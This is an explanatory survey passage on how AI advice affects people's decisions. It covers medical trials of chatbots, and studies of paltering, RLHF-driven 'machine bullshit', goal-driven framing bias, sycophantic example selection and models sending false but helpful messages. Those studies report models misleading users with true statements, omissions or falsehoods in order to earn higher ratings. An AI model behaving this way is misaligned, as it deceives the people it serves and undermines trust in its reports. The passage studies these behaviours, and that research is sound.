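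### Estimating the losses from data

A tester can estimate the payoff an ideal listener would get, even though nobody can observe such a listener. Between 2024 and 2026, Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and others developed methods that compare people with a rational benchmark. The benchmark is an imaginary decision-maker who knows how signals relate to states and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

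The usual alternative is to count how many decisions were correct. This rewards luck and counts every mistake equally, though some are worse than others. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who examines a photograph of a patient's skin. Even if psoriasis is more likely than melanoma, the doctor may do better to follow up as if it were melanoma, because a delay could do so much harm.

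Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, describe a procedure that needs only a record of the signals, a person's decisions and the true states. They start from the idea that any information a person uses must show up as variation in that person's decisions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train one statistical model to predict the true state from the person's decisions alone, and another to predict it from the decisions plus some signal, such as an AI system's prediction.
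2. For each case, find the action with the highest expected payoff under each model's prediction.
3. Score both actions against the true state and average the difference.

The result is the value the signal could still add. If it is close to zero, either the signal is useless for this decision or the person already makes full use of it. If it is large, the person is not making full use of the signal.

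The procedure would trace the missing $280 to a different source for each of the three car buyers. All three buy every car, so their decisions contain no information. For the buyer who always heard the same remark, adding the assistant's words gains nothing, but adding its evidence gains $280. For the buyer who heard no difference between "some risk" and "a little risk", adding the words is enough to recover the $280. For the buyer who was swayed by the colour, adding her own stated beliefs is enough, so the tester must have asked her for them.

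People can also have the right information and use it badly. A buyer who always did the opposite of what the evidence suggested would lose money, but an observer who knew this could profit by reversing her choices. A tester can therefore compare what the buyer earned from her decisions with what such an observer could earn from them.

An earlier study, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated the probability that a video was fake, saw an AI system's prediction, and could then revise their estimate. The system was right about 65% of the time. The study scored the answers with a version of the Brier score and examined seven features of the videos, such as graininess or a flickering face. Flickering faces were the clue that unaided people wasted most and the system wasted least. Seeing the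 system's prediction helped people use this clue, but they still left much more of its value unused than the system did, so the bare number had conveyed only part of what the system had detected.

The 2025 paper also reports an online experiment in which people improved more on their unaided decisions when the AI system had information that their own judgments did not already reflect. They improved further when an explanation showed which features of the case supplied that information.

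The method has practical limits. It needs the true states, or a good substitute for them, and enough cases to train well-calibrated models. If an assistant answers in free text, the tester must first convert the text into a form a model can use. The benchmark is also an upper bound, since it assumes the best possible use of the signals, which real users may be unable to achieve.

### What the user already knows

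An assistant's value to a user is what it adds to the user's own information. Amin and colleagues call this the marginal value:

Marginal value = value of both sources together − value of the user's own information

They prove that the marginal value can be any multiple of the information's stand-alone value, including zero. It is zero for a buyer who has already read the owner's report, if the assistant only repeats it. It can also exceed the stand-alone value. Suppose a buyer without an inspection option starts with a 0.05 probability that the car is faulty, and that two independent warning signs are each three times as common in faulty cars as in sound ones. One sign raises her probability to 0.14, still below her threshold of 0.25, so she buys. Both signs raise it to 0.32, and she walks away. An assistant that can detect only one of the signs is therefore valuable to a buyer who can spot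 the other herself, even though it has no value to a buyer who knows nothing else.

In Amin and colleagues' model, the actual benefit of an assistant is its marginal value minus a "behavioral penalty" for the user's mistakes in combining the two sources. If users always count shared evidence twice, the result depends on how much of the assistant's evidence they already have:

- With little overlap, even a weak assistant helps.
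- With moderate overlap, a weak assistant makes decisions worse, and only a strong enough one improves them.
- With a lot of overlap, users never do best by combining the assistant's advice with their own judgment. The better choice is either the human alone or, once the AI system is good enough, the AI system alone.

These results come from a mathematical model whose users never learn from their mistakes, but some evidence supports the basic pattern. Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some situations. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which found that people working with AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

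A higher benchmark score is weak evidence that an assistant will be worth more to a particular user. A trial has to recruit people who know roughly what the intended users know. For example, testing a medical assistant on medical students could understate its usefulness to the public, or overstate it if students are better at interpreting its answers.

### Trials with patients and clinicians

In the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ about medical scenarios. The trial shows how much the measured loss depends on what participants are asked. When they had to name a condition, they did far worse than the models did alone. Users often left out details, so the assistants mentioned a relevant condition less often than they did when working alone. The users then named a relevant condition less often than the assistants had mentioned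 one, a further drop of more than 30 percentage points.

The results for choosing what to do were different. Given the full scenario, the models alone recommended the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average, and participants using them chose it in fewer than 44.2%. Even a user who described everything and followed the advice exactly would have gone wrong more than 40% of the time, so most of the shortfall in decisions came from the models' own advice. Participants who used their normal sources, such as a search engine, chose about as well, so the assistants added little or nothing by comparison.

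Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, ran a similar trial with 600 people in Germany in March 2024. Each participant read one of 27 symptom descriptions by real patients and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms, so participants could not leave any out. The share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed about the same with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after).

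ChatGPT's flat overall result combines two opposite changes, because its advice made people more cautious. The published percentages imply 5 more correct choices in emergencies, 3 more in cases that needed a doctor, and 10 fewer in cases that people could have treated themselves. That is a net loss of 2 if all cases count equally. But if recognising an emergency is worth more than 1.4 times as much as getting one of the other cases right, ChatGPT's advice helped on balance. Most patients would surely put the ratio far higher. The evidence for this benefit is thin, since only 22 people in the ChatGPT group had an emergency case and the improvement was not statistically significant. Still, reporting only accuracy treats a needless trip to hospital and a missed emergency as equally bad.

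Of the 170 participants who were wrong at first and then got correct advice from Ada, only 63 switched to the right answer. The trial recorded participants' choices but not their beliefs, so it cannot show whether the other 107 doubted the advice or accepted it and still chose differently.

Later work suggests that assistants can recover some of the information users leave out. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, while the other four asked for more information before settling on a list of possible diagnoses. Among participants who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average. A fixed set of questions from medical training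 worked about as well as letting the model choose its own. The study measured whether the assistant's list contained the right diagnosis, not what users believed or did afterwards, so it covers only the first of the three losses. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes testing this stage directly, with cases that begin with vague or misspelled messages and reveal the danger gradually.

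Some tests of newer models also leave out the user. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models with both exam-style questions and messages written as a patient might write them. They were responding to a report that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They argue that this figure reflects a test that forced the model to pick a letter and stopped it from asking questions. If they are right, the models' own advice has become a smaller source of loss than it was in the Oxford trial, but an experiment without human participants cannot measure how much of that advice reaches users.

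Clinicians can combine an assistant's advice with more knowledge of their own, but they can still trust it too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians were more accurate with a language model's help but also showed false reliance on it.

A trial in Kenya tracked the effects of AI advice through to outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model that checked their notes. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated about 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged the officers' decision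 to follow the advice or not justified in only 28.4% of cases, so much of the advice's value seems to have been lost after the officers received it.

Officers with the model wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. But treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose officers didn't have the model. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the model (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% range of 0.55 to 1.08 is also consistent with no effect. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and the researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000. Few developers could run a trial of that size for each new model, so most testers will have to judge users' decisions by the evidence available at the time of the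 decision.

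## True statements that mislead

With an inspection on offer, the costliest thing the assistant could tell the car buyer was true. Reply B, "it passed its last inspection", left her $1,600 worse off than silence because she then bought the car without an inspection of her own. The words alone could not have done this. She had to add something to them, and each way of misleading people with the truth relies on an assumption they make about the speaker:

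- Omission leaves out a fact that would have changed the listener's mind. It works if she assumes that the speaker would have mentioned anything important.
- Selective emphasis keeps every fact but gives the reassuring ones more space, an earlier place or warmer wording. It works if she assumes that prominence reflects importance.
- Implicature is what a remark suggests beyond its literal meaning. If the buyer asks about the gearbox and hears about an inspection, she assumes that the answer is relevant, so the inspector must have checked the gearbox.
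- A biased sample consists of true examples that all point the same way. It works if she assumes that the examples are typical.

A biased sample of genuine reviews can greatly distort a buyer's beliefs. Suppose 90% of owners are satisfied if a car's gearbox design is sound and 50% if it is faulty. A buyer puts the chance of a faulty design at 0.2, and the assistant quotes three satisfied owners. If she thinks the assistant picked them at random, her probability falls to 0.04, low enough to buy without an inspection. But if the assistant searched twenty reviews for three good ones, it would almost certainly have found them whether the design was sound or faulty. The quotations are then almost no evidence about the design, so her probability should stay at about 0.2.

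### Paltering between people

Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. In *Artful Paltering* (2016), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues distinguish it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which means staying silent about a mistaken belief. In one of their scenarios, a used car has twice failed to start in the past year, and a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. "This car has never had problems" would be a lie. A seller who palters replies that the car drives smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather.

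To compare the effects, the researchers had 80 students negotiate face to face over the sale of a piece of land. The land was worth much more for commercial than for residential development. Each student played the seller and asked the buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers, about plans for commercial development. The buyer always had such plans, and either admitted them, denied them, or paltered with remarks such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

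| | Truth | Palter | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who believed the buyer planned commercial use | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Lowest price sellers would accept, on average | $53.6 million | $46.5 million | $45.2 million |
| Sellers' rating of the buyer's honesty after learning the truth (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The palter did nearly as much damage as the lie, and none of the differences between the two was statistically significant. Checking whether the buyer's statements were true would group the palter with the truth, whereas testing the sellers' beliefs or decisions would group it with the lie.

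People who palter judge it more leniently than the people they mislead do. In an online version of the experiment with 98 pairs, buyers instructed to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers, after learning the truth, rated it at 2.8. Rogers and colleagues explain that the palterer thinks about whether the words were accurate, while the person misled thinks about the false impression. In another experiment, 71% of participants chose to palter when the alternative was the truth, but only 55% chose to lie, although lying gave a better chance of a sale. A company whose assistant palters could therefore sincerely believe that the assistant is honest. Its users may also be less forgiving than usual, because people judge paltering more harshly when it answers a direct question, and most of what assistants say is in answer to direct questions.

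One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has faced accusations of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about the origin of this paper's data, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data only for a survey of executives. None of the results above come from that survey.

### What training on ratings can do

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models learn to palter, or mislead with true statements, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that shows no regard for truth.

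Their Bullshit Index measures how little a model's claims depend on its beliefs. For each statement, p is the probability the model gives to its being true, and y is 1 if the model claims it is true and 0 if it claims it is false. The index is:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

r = (average p when y = 1 − average p when y = 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true.

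Suppose an assistant thinks that four gearboxes have a 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 chance of being sound. If it calls the first two sound and the others faulty, r is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it calls the first and last sound and the other two faulty, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it always claims the opposite of what it believes, r is −0.95 and the index is again 0.05. A consistent liar and an honest assistant get the same score because the index measures indifference to the truth, not dishonesty. The index also doesn't capture paltering, which needs no false claim, so Liang and colleagues counted that separately.

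Their main experiment took place in a simulated shop. A customer sees three products and their prices and asks for one with a particular feature, while only the assistant has information about features. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied whether this information listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or left it out. The table gives the share of answers in which Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature:

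| Assistant's information about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. According to Liang and colleagues, the model's statements about the products had become less tied to its internal estimates of what was true, though those estimates were not much less accurate than before.

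Those claims are plain falsehoods or guesses, which a statement check can catch. The researchers also used a language model, o3-mini, to look for four subtler forms of bullshit. They estimated how each form affected the payoff from people's purchases, holding the other three constant.

| | Increase after RLHF | Effect on payoff before RLHF | Effect on payoff after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
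| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words, such as "some" and "may" | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |

After RLHF, paltering became more common and was the most harmful of the four. The answers also became more popular, and more than 80% received the top satisfaction rating. Someone who rates an answer right after reading it cannot penalise a problem that appears only after the purchase. Developers can weaken the incentive to palter by having people rate answers once they know the outcome.

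In one example, a customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the model named the two cleaners that had one and picked the cheaper, at $302. After RLHF, it recommended a $268 cleaner as the cheapest that "may" meet the requirement. It praised the bagless design but didn't mention that it had no information about the filter. It also called the cleaner popular with customers, without any information to support this. The answer combines a palter with weasel words and an unverified claim, and such overlaps make it hard to tell which of them caused the harm.

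The evidence for the increase in false claims is fairly strong, because the researchers controlled what the assistant knew. The evidence that paltering does the most harm is weaker, since the regression compares answers that may differ in other ways. For instance, a model might palter most when the shop has nothing suitable, and those customers would do badly anyway.

People also found paltering hard to identify. When ten participants judged each of 30 answers, their agreement on paltering was only 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This low agreement isn't surprising, since participants saw only the question and the answer, and a palter is hard to recognise without knowing what the speaker left out. The judge model matched the majority in 70% of cases, including every case where at least 80% of participants agreed.

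The RLHF results come from two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, and the large increases come from the shopping scenario. RLHF increased paltering (misleading with true statements) by only about 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, and by 4.1% on political questions.

### Newer models keep the facts and change the framing

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4. Each of their 160 scenarios contains three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. The models summarised the six facts for the same reader under two sets of instructions. One set was neutral, and the other gave the model a role in an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. Neither told the model to hide or distort anything.

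The models included almost all of the unfavourable facts, 98.5% when they had an institutional goal and 99.6% when they did not. But the goal changed the order and wording. Across pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable one came first about 11 percentage points more often. All 12 model versions also described the facts more favourably, on average by the equivalent of one mention in five changing from neutral to favourable. For example, "just $8,900" keeps the figure but makes a cost sound small. A checker looking for false or missing facts would find little wrong with these summaries.

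The two GPT-5.4 models shifted the least, and DeepSeek v4 with reasoning on shifted the most. Reasoning increased the distortion in some models and reduced it in others. In legal scenarios, most models hardly shifted, which suggests they can summarise neutrally even when they have a goal.

These results probably reflect obedience more than a spontaneous tendency to mislead, because the institution had asked for a summary that served its goal. Still, many companies give their assistants such goals. A small language model judged the wording, and the scores measure the summaries, not what readers came to believe.

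Omission may be more common when the task does not require the model to go through a list of facts. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The average omission score was 49.7 in scenarios that encouraged omission, while the average fabrication score was 6.2 in scenarios that encouraged fabrication. The omission score is probably too high, because the judge sometimes penalised answers for leaving out details the user did not need.

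An assistant can also leave out its own doubts. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) examined documents that contradict a model's knowledge. The five frontier models studied differed substantially in how openly they disclosed these conflicts to users without being asked.

### Examples that agree with the user

Some true statements mislead without favouring any fixed conclusion. A sycophantic model, for example, tends to agree with whatever the user believes. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat the examples such a model gives as a biased sample, and prove that they can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly from them.

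The user starts with a probability P(h) for each hypothesis h. She tells the assistant one of them, h*, choosing each with the probability she gives it. The assistant replies with an example d that is typical of a world in which h* is true, so it picks d with probability P(d | h*). She believes that the example comes from the real world and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d), where P(d) = Σ P(d | h*) × P(h*)

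P(d) is the probability she gives to seeing the example. It is also exactly how often the assistant produces it, averaged over the hypotheses she might name. Her average belief after the conversation is therefore:

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h)

Both sums run over all possible examples, and the probabilities P(d | h) add up to 1, so on average a user's belief in each hypothesis stays the same. The calculation does not include the real state of the world, so the examples cannot bring her closer to it. Yet each user keeps seeing examples that fit her own hypothesis and becomes increasingly sure of it.

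Many buyers who all assign a 0.2 probability to a gearbox design being faulty would split into two groups. Four in five would tell the assistant that the design is sound and hear mostly from satisfied owners. The rest would call it faulty and hear more complaints. After enough examples, everyone would be almost certain of what they first said. Their average probability would still be 0.2, but if the true chance of a fault is also 0.2, their expected Brier score would double from 0.16 to 0.32.

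Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a version of Peter Wason's 1960 number game. Participants had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from GPT-5.1.

Suppose the true rule is "any three even numbers", and an assistant shows 8-10-12 to a participant who has guessed "even numbers that go up by two". The example fits the true rule, so the assistant has said nothing false. But among the numbers up to 100, only 48 sequences fit the guess, while 125,000 fit the true rule. If the assistant had drawn 8-10-12 at random from the sequences that fit the rule, the example would favour the guess over the true rule by a factor of about 2,600. If the assistant chose it to match the guess, it is no evidence for the guess.

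| Sequences from the assistant | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default model's results were statistically similar to those of the version that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Random sequences led to five times as many discoveries of the rule as the default model did. They also greatly reduced participants' confidence, appropriately, since most were still wrong. In a fifth condition, the assistant had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. Flattery itself therefore seems to hinder discovery less than the choice of examples does.

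The number game was abstract, had low stakes and took about five minutes. More people dropped out of the group with random sequences, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Dropout on this scale could hardly explain a gap of almost 24 percentage points in discovery rates. The difference between default GPT-5.1 and the contradicting version is less certain because it only just reached significance in a one-sided test.

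### When silence gives the speaker away

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that omission should fail to mislead if the speaker can prove any true claim. A sceptical listener will treat silence as bad news, so the speaker will end up revealing everything.

Suppose five sellers have certificates showing that the chance of a fault in their cars is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and that a buyer pays more for a safer car. If nobody shows a certificate, she assumes the average, 0.3. The sellers at 0.1 and 0.2 can get a higher price by showing theirs. The average among the silent sellers is then 0.4, so the seller at 0.3 shows one too. That raises the average to 0.45, and the seller at 0.4 follows. Only the worst seller stays silent, so the buyer knows that a silent seller's car has a 0.5 chance of a fault. Economists call this process unravelling.

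The same reasoning applies to selective truths. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a salesman who shows a customer a chart that favours one furnace. A sceptical customer would ask which charts he didn't show. Similarly, a car buyer who asks about the gearbox and is told about an inspection instead should suspect a problem with the gearbox. If all users reasoned like this, developers would have little need to test for omissions.

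The argument requires the listener to know that the speaker has the relevant evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling fails when the listener is unsure how much evidence there is and the speaker cannot prove a lack of it. Suppose the assistant has evidence about the gearbox for only one car in five, and mentions it only when the gearbox is sound. Silence then raises the buyer's probability of a fault from 0.20 to 0.24. That is below 0.25, her threshold when no inspection is on offer, so she still buys. Users rarely know what evidence a language model has, so it can often leave out unfavourable evidence without raising much suspicion.

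*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) also mentions costly disclosure as a reason for failure. For an assistant, the drawback is a longer answer. Users don't want every caveat, so the assistant may have left out a fact because it seemed too minor.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that unravelling can also fail when the listener has only a few possible actions. Suppose the price is fixed and three sellers have cars with fault probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If all three stay silent, the buyer assumes the average, 0.2, and is willing to buy any of the cars. The two safer sellers gain nothing by showing their certificates, so the third can stay silent too and sell a car the buyer would have refused if she had known its fault probability.

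Finally, people may not be sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback, which users of an assistant seldom get.

Paltering makes scepticism even harder, because the listener gets an answer and may not notice what it leaves out. The students selling land had asked a direct question, knew that the buyer wanted a low price and received an evasive reply. According to disclosure theory, they should have suspected the worst, but only 8% concluded that the buyer planned commercial development. Sycophancy is also hard for a sceptic to correct for. She can allow for a salesman's bias because she knows its direction, but a sycophantic assistant is biased towards whatever she already thinks.

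### How far benchmarks cover omission and framing

If users cannot protect themselves from misleading truths, testers need to look for them directly, and so far few do. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews 50 benchmarks for deception in language models. It distinguishes fabrication, which produces false content, from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", which misleads through framing, selective emphasis or implicature. All 50 benchmarks test fabrication, but only nine test omission. Only three touch on pragmatic distortion, and none makes it the main subject. Of those three, one uses a social deduction game, one tests for sycophancy that accepts a user's framing, and one tests for unethical persuasion.

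JANUS, which appeared later in 2026, is mainly about framing and emphasis. Giannouris and colleagues compare it with eight earlier evaluations and rate none of the eight as fully covering omission.

Shi and colleagues suggest extending existing benchmarks. A test that checks whether an assistant's claims about a car are true could also check whether it reports all the relevant facts and whether its framing misleads. Testers would need a list of the relevant facts. JANUS has one because the researchers checked six facts for each scenario in advance, which is possible only in invented scenarios. To find out whether the framing misleads, testers would still have to ask listeners.

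## False or overstated statements that help

False or overstated statements can help people. Reply C, "the gearbox is faulty", went beyond the assistant's evidence, but it kept the car buyer from a bad purchase when she had no way to inspect the car. People often use helpful inaccuracies in everyday speech and teaching. Whether these deceive anyone depends largely on whether the listener knows they are approximate.

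### Rounding, models, generalisations and rain

Rounding rarely deceives, because speaker and listener both know the convention. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that people often round the time to a multiple of five minutes when asked, but give the exact time to someone who is setting a watch. A listener who hears "half past three" at 3:28 allows for an error of a few minutes, so her belief about the time is accurate enough even though the statement is false.

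Physics students learn an idealised model of a gas whose particles take up no space and do not attract one another, although no such gas exists. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls idealisations of this kind "felicitous falsehoods". *True Enough* (2017) argues that they are a lasting part of scientific understanding because they show features of real things that a complete description would obscure. A model is true enough if its departures from the truth are negligible for the purpose at hand. The ideal gas is true enough for the air in a bicycle pump, but not for carbon dioxide that is close to turning liquid. Physicists know this and so are not deceived, but students know it only if their teacher says that the ideal gas is a model.

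A dropped qualification is harder to notice. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" omits whose events and by how much. Peters and Bertazzoli (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, found that laypeople judged such claims more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A scientist may write the statin sentence for colleagues who fill in the missing limits, but a lay reader may take it as a claim about everyone.

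Language models have tended to drop the limits on scientific findings when summarising them. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a summary as broader if it extended a finding about some patients to patients in general, put a past-tense result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with expert summaries of the same medical articles. Asking for accuracy often led to more broad claims. On medical abstracts, DeepSeek's summaries drew broad conclusions more often than the originals did, and asking for accuracy widened the gap from 26 to 67 percentage points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it narrowed the gap from 11 to 4. The newest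 models tested date from early 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence supported the broader claims, so some of them may be correct.

Simplification also has benefits. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with a scientific or technical background preferred a model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. But readers can find a text easier and still misunderstand it, and *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) cites several studies in which simplification made texts more readable but introduced errors and omissions.

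Speakers can also overstate a probability. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reported that when the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers blame a forecaster more for unexpected rain than for unexpected sunshine, so a commercial forecaster has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

Many viewers lose nothing by this, since they would leave the umbrella at home at either 5% or 20%. But suppose a couple can hire a marquee for $200 to prevent $2,000 of rain damage at their wedding. The marquee is worth hiring if the chance of rain is above 10%. At 5%, the expected damage is only $100, so the forecast of "20%" leads them to spend $100 more than the risk justifies. If they knew about the bias, they could read "20%" as 5% and save the money, but they can't detect the bias from the forecast alone.

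### Mushrooms and tour guides

The signalling-bandit game separates the truth of a message from its usefulness. A tour guide tells a tourist the value of one feature of the local mushrooms, and the tourist then picks one of three mushrooms. A mushroom's value is its colour value plus its pattern value. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2. Spots are worth +1, a solid pattern 0 and stripes −1. Only the guide knows these values.

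Suppose the patch contains a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). In their 2021 simulations, Sumers and colleagues assumed a literal listener with no other information, to whom every unmentioned feature seems to be worth 0 on average. The listener picks each mushroom with a probability proportional to e^(3 × its apparent value), which usually but not always means the one that seems best. For this patch, the messages have the following effects:

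| Message | True? | Chance of picking the best mushroom | Average value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | – | 33% | −0.67 |
| "Red is 0" | yes | 33% | −0.67 |
| "Spots are +1" | yes | 91% | 0.77 |
| "Spots are +2" | no | 99.5% | 0.99 |

Telling the tourist that "red is 0" is accurate but doesn't help, because the tourist already expected 0. The false statement "spots are +2" is more useful than the accurate "spots are +1", but only because the tourist doesn't reliably pick the mushroom that seems best. A tourist who always did would do equally well with either message about spots.

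The model of the speaker adds up the two goals:

Speaker's utility = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × truth

A message's helpfulness is the average value of the tourist's pick, and its truthfulness is +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. A speaker with λ = 0 cares only about truthfulness, and one with λ = 1 cares only about helpfulness. In this patch, the false message "spots are +2" has a higher utility than the true message "spots are +1" only if λ is above 0.90. If "red is 0" were the only true message available, the false message would have the higher utility at any λ above about 0.55. Having a useful true message available therefore removes most of the reason to exaggerate.

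Sumers and colleagues ran two experiments in which people played the guide. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation for a computer version of the model, lists the weights that best fitted their choices. The best-fitting λ was 0.55 when participants could send any of 30 messages, and 0.75 when they decided whether to say a given message or stay silent. Instructions that stressed truth lowered these weights to 0.35 and 0.15, and instructions that stressed relevance raised them to 0.85 and 0.90. People apparently adjust the balance between truth and relevance to suit the task.

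### Language models as guides

In 2024, Liu and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models. Each model chose from the 30 messages, either directly or after reasoning step by step. The first figure in each cell is for direct answers and the second for answers after reasoning.

| Model | True messages | Weight on helpfulness (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 0.35 → 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% → 100% | 0.32 → 0.35 |
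| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% → 96% | 0.15 → 0.30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 91% → 57% | 0.50 → 0.85 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63% → 55% | 0.55 → 0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 59% → 57% | 0.68 → 0.90 |
| Llama 2 70B | 41% → 56% | 0.56 → 0.80 |

The evidence that reasoning raised the weight on helpfulness was extremely strong for four of the seven models. The weight can rise even when the share of true messages also rises, as happened with the base version of Llama 2. Reasoning made that model's falsehoods less like errors and more like white lies, since 83% of them helped the tourist with reasoning and only 35% did without it.

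The two strongest models never needed them. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo sent only true messages, and about 90% of those were helpful.

Some of the weaker models' falsehoods were also less useful than a true message would have been. In one example, the patch contained a striped red mushroom worth +1, a striped green one worth −1 and a spotted blue one worth −2. Llama 2 Chat's reasoning gave its aim as guiding the tourist to the red mushroom, but it then told the tourist that stripes were worth +2, when they were worth 0. This steered the tourist away from the blue mushroom but didn't help them choose between the red and green ones, which were both striped. The true message "red is +1" would have singled out the best mushroom.

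In a second experiment, the models had to choose whether to say a given message or stay silent. With neutral instructions and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's weight on helpfulness was 0.06, and 94% of the messages it chose to say were true. When the instructions said its job was to help people find tasty mushrooms and allowed it to lie, the weight rose to 0.75 and the share of true messages fell to 44%. People had shown the same weight without being told they could lie.

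The models in this study are about three years old, and later research on reasoning and honesty has used different tasks. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied polite speech, such as what a speaker says about a cake that deserves one star out of five. By default, models with reasoning switched on presented themselves as more concerned with informing the listener, and less with being kind, than models without it. When instructed to make someone feel good, all the model families shifted towards a pattern resembling sycophancy, most sharply with a small amount of reasoning.

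*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made models, including Gemma 3 and Gemini 3 Flash, more likely to recommend the honest option in moral dilemmas, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's analysis. Longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. This is consistent with the mushroom results, because the lie in these dilemmas usually benefits the person telling it, while a false message about mushrooms benefits the person who hears it.

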